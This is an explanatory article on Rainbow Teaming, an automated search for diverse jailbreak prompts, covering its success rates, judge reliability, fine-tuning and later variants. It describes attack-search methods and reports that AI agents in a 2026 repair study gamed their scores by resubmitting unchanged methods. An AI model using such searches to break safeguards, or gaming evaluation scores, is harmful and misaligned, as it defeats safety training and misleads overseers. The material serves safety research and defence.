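| Asks for helpful and safe answers | 51% | 74% |

Meta had written the safety instruction itself, then withdrawn it because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. The instruction is easy to add but is only a partial defence.

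Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises a prompt to get a particular harmful answer from another. They tested both methods on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set. With the same model writing the attacks, Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts and PAIR produced 2,000, though these counts do not measure how much computation each method used. The benchmark's own classifier found 8 successes for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR, while Llama Guard found 66 and 14. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were also more varied.

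### Trivia questions and cyberattacks

The same search can find prompts that elicit wrong answers instead of unsafe ones. For trivia, Samvelyan and colleagues sorted questions by topic, question word and length. A larger model answered each question alongside the Target, and the Judge decided whether the question was factual and whether the larger model's answer was better. If both were true, the question entered the archive with a fitness of 1. Other questions could enter only an empty cell, with a fitness of 0.1, to serve as stepping stones.

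The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch, and average fitness was 0.91 compared with 0.79. One question led the Target to name the ship in *Moby-Dick* as the USS Enterprise. The method has no answer key, so it will miss questions that both models get wrong, and it may record a failure when only the larger model is wrong.

In the cybersecurity trial, the program searched for prompts that drew insecure code or help with an attack. An automatic test called CyberSecEval rated 100% of the final prompts as successful against all four Targets. Human experts put the figure at 94% for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for the larger version of each model. The perfect automatic score is not surprising, because the search used CyberSecEval's procedure to choose its prompts. The experts' figures are much better evidence, though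 they come from a single run.

### Cost

Each iteration requires two calls to the Mutator, one to the Target and four to the Judge. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore requires 14,000 calls, each of which handles a batch of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues give the usual batch size as 16 in one place and 32 in another, so a run generates between 32,000 and 64,000 new prompts to fill 100 cells. A run typically took about two days on a cluster where they had access to 128 to 256 A100 graphics processors.

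Samvelyan and his colleagues consider the method's cost competitive with that of paying people to write attacks. They also suggest that misuse is less likely because of this cost and because the method is poor at producing one specific harmful answer. They withheld the instructions they gave the Mutator to make misuse harder. Cost will deter misuse less as computing gets cheaper.

### How reliable the success rates are

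To check the classifiers, four of the paper's authors labelled 100 of the Target's answers by hand. On average they found 70% unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. These rates are below 92% because some answers came from a model with the safety instruction. The authors agreed with one another on 83% of the answers, with GPT-4 on 81% and with Llama Guard on 78%. Two people who each called 70% of the answers unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time, so the authors' 83% agreement with one another is only about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

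Samvelyan and colleagues say on their project page that human experiments validated the AI evaluators. That is a generous description of a single session with 100 answers and no outside labellers. But the labellers did not know what success rate the classifiers had found, and GPT-4 judged slightly fewer attacks successful than they did, so the check gives no sign that GPT-4 exaggerated the attacks' success.

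*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more reason to doubt automatic judges. It tested four of them, including a newer version of Llama Guard, against 6,642 human labels. When the sample contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, the cases were difficult because the audit used only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful. People agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of them.

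That selection explains part of the poor result, but attacks select in a similar way. Some attacks in the audit tried up to 10,000 times per request, and with that many attempts a judge will eventually mislabel a harmless answer as harmful. Rainbow Teaming also makes tens of thousands of attempts and keeps the prompts its Judge picks. Its main protection against this error is that GPT-4, which did the final count, had no part in choosing the prompts.

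Automatic judges do better on less selective data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six of them on two sets of human labels and finds that several agree well with people, including one from HarmBench, whose classifier was also in the audit, but that the choice of evaluator still changed the measured success rate. *ShallowDefend* (2026) likewise reports only moderate correlation between judges and warns against treating one judge's success rate as the truth. Samvelyan and colleagues reported two classifiers for most of their results, which is why the disagreements are visible.

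The largest disagreement is on JailbreakBench, where one classifier found 8 successes in 1,000 prompts and the other found 66. There is some reason to trust the lower number more. The benchmark's paper, *JailbreakBench* (2024), tested six candidate classifiers against the labels of three experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time. *MultiBreak* (2026), another benchmark paper, reports that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe.

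A small error rate would be enough to explain the gap. Each prompt had four chances to draw an unsafe answer, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers would flag about 78 of 1,000 prompts even if every answer were safe. Llama Guard cannot be that unreliable on every kind of answer, since it flagged only 14 of PAIR's 2,000 prompts. But an answer that discusses the dangerous subject without giving real help is much harder to classify than a flat refusal.

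Both counts are also far below 92%. On JailbreakBench, the model has to produce specific harmful content for an attack to succeed, while in the main experiments any sufficiently unsafe answer counted as a success. So the 92% does not mean that an attacker who wants a particular piece of dangerous information will get it 92% of the time.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only when researchers specify what counts as success, which requests they are sampling and what the attacker is allowed to do. For Rainbow Teaming, the attacker could make tens of thousands of attempts against a model without a system prompt, and the 92% counts only the 100 prompts kept at the end of the search. The figure means that for roughly 92 of the 100 cells, the search found at least one prompt whose answer GPT-4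 classified as unsafe. This is useful to a developer looking for gaps in a model's safety training, but it does not measure how often ordinary hostile users succeed, since they make far fewer attempts and do not spread them evenly over the grid.

The attack success rate is also a poor way to rank models, because the search adapts to each Target and keeps going until most cells are full. Llama 2-chat 7B and Mistral 7B have similar rates, at 92% and 98%. But of the prompts found against Mistral, 96% succeeded on Mistral and 1% on Llama 2.

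## Fine-tuning, use in Llama models and tests by others

Samvelyan and his colleagues retrained a model using prompts from Rainbow Teaming. The retrained model resisted almost every prompt of the same kind, but 39% of the prompts from a new search still succeeded. Meta has used the method in training its Llama models, and several other groups have modified it.

### The fine-tuning experiment

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives of 100 prompts each. They used 12 archives for training and kept 3 for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B, a larger version of the same model, wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the 7B model to give these refusals.

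| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts, by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the 300 held-out prompts, by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench, by Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a new Rainbow Teaming search, by GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge of academic subjects) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
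| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The last two scores come from reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer.

A rate of 0.3% means about one of the 300 held-out prompts still drew an unsafe answer, so the model had learned more than the wording of its training prompts. But the test was fairly easy, because the held-out prompts came from the same Mutator as the training prompts and covered the same 100 combinations of risk category and attack style. The search had also chosen them for their success against the model before retraining.

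The 39% comes from a much harder test, in which the search ran for another 2,000 iterations against the retrained model to look for weaknesses the training had left. The 0.3% is a reasonable guide to what happens when an attacker reuses old prompts, but the 39% is a better guide if the attacker can run a new search. The drop from 92% to 39% is still a large improvement, since both searches ran for the same number of iterations.

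The drop in PAIR's success rate from 14% to 0% looks like evidence of protection against a different kind of attack, but 14% was already low. That figure seems to be PAIR's 14 successful prompts from the earlier comparison divided by the 100 harmful requests, although those prompts covered only 11 of the requests. Samvelyan and colleagues don't say whether they ran PAIR again on the retrained model or only replayed its old prompts. If they only replayed them, the 0% has the same weakness as the 0.3%.

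Every training example ended in a refusal, so the training risked making the model refuse too much. The helpfulness score fell only slightly, which is reassuring, and Samvelyan and colleagues expect that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would prevent the drop. However, they report no test of the retrained model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. An average score over ordinary requests could easily miss refusals of this kind.

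They also did not train a second model on 1,200 refusals to less varied prompts. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the prompts are useful training data, but not that their variety is the reason. They expected more rounds of attack and fine-tuning to make the model more robust, but they completed only one. With more rounds, the attacks' success rate might keep falling, or it might level off while the model refuses more and more.

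### Use in Llama models

In his thesis, Samvelyan writes that Rainbow Teaming has helped evaluate and improve Meta's Llama models from version 3.1 onwards. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) mentions the method in only one sentence, as one of several techniques for generating extra adversarial prompts for safety training. The others were using carefully written instructions to get examples from a model and mutating existing prompts to fit newly discovered attacks. Most of the safety training data came from people, and Meta found that its quality mattered more than its quantity.

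This confirms that Meta used the method in training, but not that it used it for evaluation. Meta's safety benchmarks consisted of human-written prompts, and its red-teaming relied on human experts, with some help from automated conversations similar to PAIR. Samvelyan worked at Meta during his PhD and may know of internal uses that the company did not describe.

Meta does not report the effect of Rainbow Teaming separately. It reports how often the finished models broke its safety rules and how often they refused harmless requests. These rates reflect all of its safety data and training methods together, so Rainbow Teaming's contribution could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

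To limit excessive refusals, Meta also trained on "borderline" prompts, which resemble adversarial prompts but deserve a helpful answer, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta found that its 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B model to become comparably safe, and that smaller models were worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. The results of fine-tuning Llama 2-chat 7B may therefore not apply to larger models.

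### Limits and proposed extensions

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that people have to choose the archive's categories in advance, that each cell holds only one prompt, and that the search needs a lot of computing power. In the last chapter of his thesis, Samvelyan proposes five extensions:

- Let the archive add categories when the search discovers new kinds of attack.
- Use several different Mutators, or let the way they rewrite prompts evolve during the search.
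- Have the Judge reason step by step before it decides, or replace it with a panel of judges.
- Store several prompts in each cell, and cover more languages and other types of input.
- Learn from feedback from an external environment instead of relying only on the Judge.

Other researchers have tried storing more prompts and varying the Mutator. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. In each iteration, its Mutator writes 20 candidates, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 estimates how likely the answer to each one is to be unsafe. Every sufficiently different candidate with a score above 0.6 goes into the archive. Because the program scores each answer separately, it doesn't have to compare every new prompt with all the prompts already in the cell.

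Dang and colleagues ran both methods against four models, starting from six sets of harmful questions. The table shows the methods' success rates, averaged over the six sets.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all stored prompts | RainbowPlus, highest-scoring prompt per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 71% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 82% | 92% |
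| Ministral 8B | 59% | 88% | 96% |

RainbowPlus also stored about 6,400 to 10,400 prompts per model, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, and in most cases its prompts were similarly varied. The larger number is useful to developers who want a lot of training data.

The success rates are less convincing. RainbowPlus adds a prompt only if the small classifier rates the response as probably unsafe, whereas Rainbow Teaming keeps the best prompt it has for a cell even if that prompt fails. RainbowPlus would therefore have a higher share of successful stored prompts even if both methods were equally good at finding attacks. The final count used a larger version of Llama Guard 3, which may share some of the smaller version's mistakes. A search can exploit such mistakes, as happened with Llama Guard in the original experiments.

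Dang and colleagues designed one of the two methods and ran both, so this was also not an independent test. Their Mutator had 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the original experiments, and the search ran for half as many iterations. Against Gemma, Rainbow Teaming ran for 1.2 hours and RainbowPlus for 8.4, although RainbowPlus was faster against Llama and Qwen. The results are decent evidence that Rainbow Teaming works poorly with a small Mutator, but they don't show how the two methods would compare under the original conditions.

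In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues tested RainbowPlus on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and compared it with nine other methods, not including Rainbow Teaming. Its average success rate over 12 models was 81%, compared with 77% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the next best method. It was also about nine times as fast and needed only one graphics processor, so this kind of search need not take as much computing power as the original. RainbowPlus succeeded far more often on old open models than on newer closed ones, with rates of 79% on Llama 2-chat 7B and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano. AutoDAN-Turbo's rate on GPT-4.1 Nano was 20.5%.

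*PersonaTeaming* (2025) introduces a method in which the Mutator rewrites prompts from the point of view of different people, including expert red-teamers and ordinary users. The method can also generate new personas during the search. This resembles Samvelyan's proposal for more varied Mutators, but the variety comes from personas rather than different models.

*AgenticRed* (2026) evolves entire red-teaming systems. Its archive starts with systems that people designed. A language model then programs several new ones, tests them on a benchmark, and keeps the best. It also passes on a record of which prompts succeeded and failed. In Rainbow Teaming, people design the search and only the prompts evolve, so evolving the whole system is a bigger step towards open-endedness than adding cells to a grid.

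Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, using reinforcement learning to train several attacker models that specialise in different risks and styles. They store the training examples in a grid like the one in MAP-Elites. Once trained, the models can write new attacks without running a search for each one. The method covered about 28% more combinations of risk and style than leading methods that train a single attacker, and scored 26% higher on a combined measure of quality and variety.

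These gains are relative to other trained attackers, so they do not show that the method beats Rainbow Teaming. Wang and colleagues criticise methods that search for individual prompts, which they say often produce repetitive attacks that transfer poorly to other models. Rainbow Teaming's results only partly support the complaint about transfer, since its prompts were about half as successful on a new model as on the original. Wang and colleagues also suggest using Rainbow Teaming's prompts as starting material for their attackers.

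Fixed categories have proved harder to remove. Dang and colleagues list them among the weaknesses of RainbowPlus, and Wang and colleagues take their risk categories from Llama Guard 3 and most of their attack styles from Rainbow Teaming. Ruby Teaming, a 2024 variant, adds a memory of successful attacks as a third dimension of the archive, which helps the search reuse what it has found but does not give it new categories. In a table comparing red-teaming methods, *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) marks Rainbow Teaming as lacking both a memory of attacks and the ability to discover new ones. The second mark is harsh, because the search does produce new prompts and new combinations of styles, although it cannot add new styles to its list.

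Later variants have not clearly improved the Judge either. RainbowPlus replaces its comparisons with a score from a small classifier, which takes less compute but is less careful than the judging Samvelyan proposed. According to Dang and colleagues, Ferret, another 2024 variant, also aimed mainly at efficiency and variety.

Samvelyan also suggested applying the same principles to coding, mathematics and the use of software tools. In his SPARQ paper, the search produces reasoning problems for training a model, rather than prompts that make it misbehave.

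### Automated repair in 2026

In the 2024 experiment, people chose the training method and the program supplied the prompts. By August 2026, AI agents could also search for the training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten kinds of failure in small open models, one kind at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

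Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours and could see what the other agents had tried. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

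closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gives safe answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, it has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. It falls to zero if one benchmark doesn't improve, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easiest one. The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests by adding a string of text, using role-play or rewording them.

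For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, but the results did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. This supports Samvelyan's view that repairs need to be tested in varied ways. Variety among the repair methods mattered less, since agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not get better scores.

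Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result shows how much repeated experimentation can achieve, but it does not show that the agents have better ideas than people.

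A further experiment used a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, created the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best training set had only about 2,400 examples. Training on this set brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any training set that made the model refuse more harmless requests, a check that the Rainbow Teaming experiment lacked. The 65% is probably somewhat inflated, because Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its best attempt.

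In the main experiments, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the tests. They did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

The agents can only repair failures that people already know how to measure. For new failures, Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that turn a few examples into a full test. A search like Rainbow Teaming could help find many variations of a known failure, but as long as people have to choose its categories, it is much less likely to reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought of.
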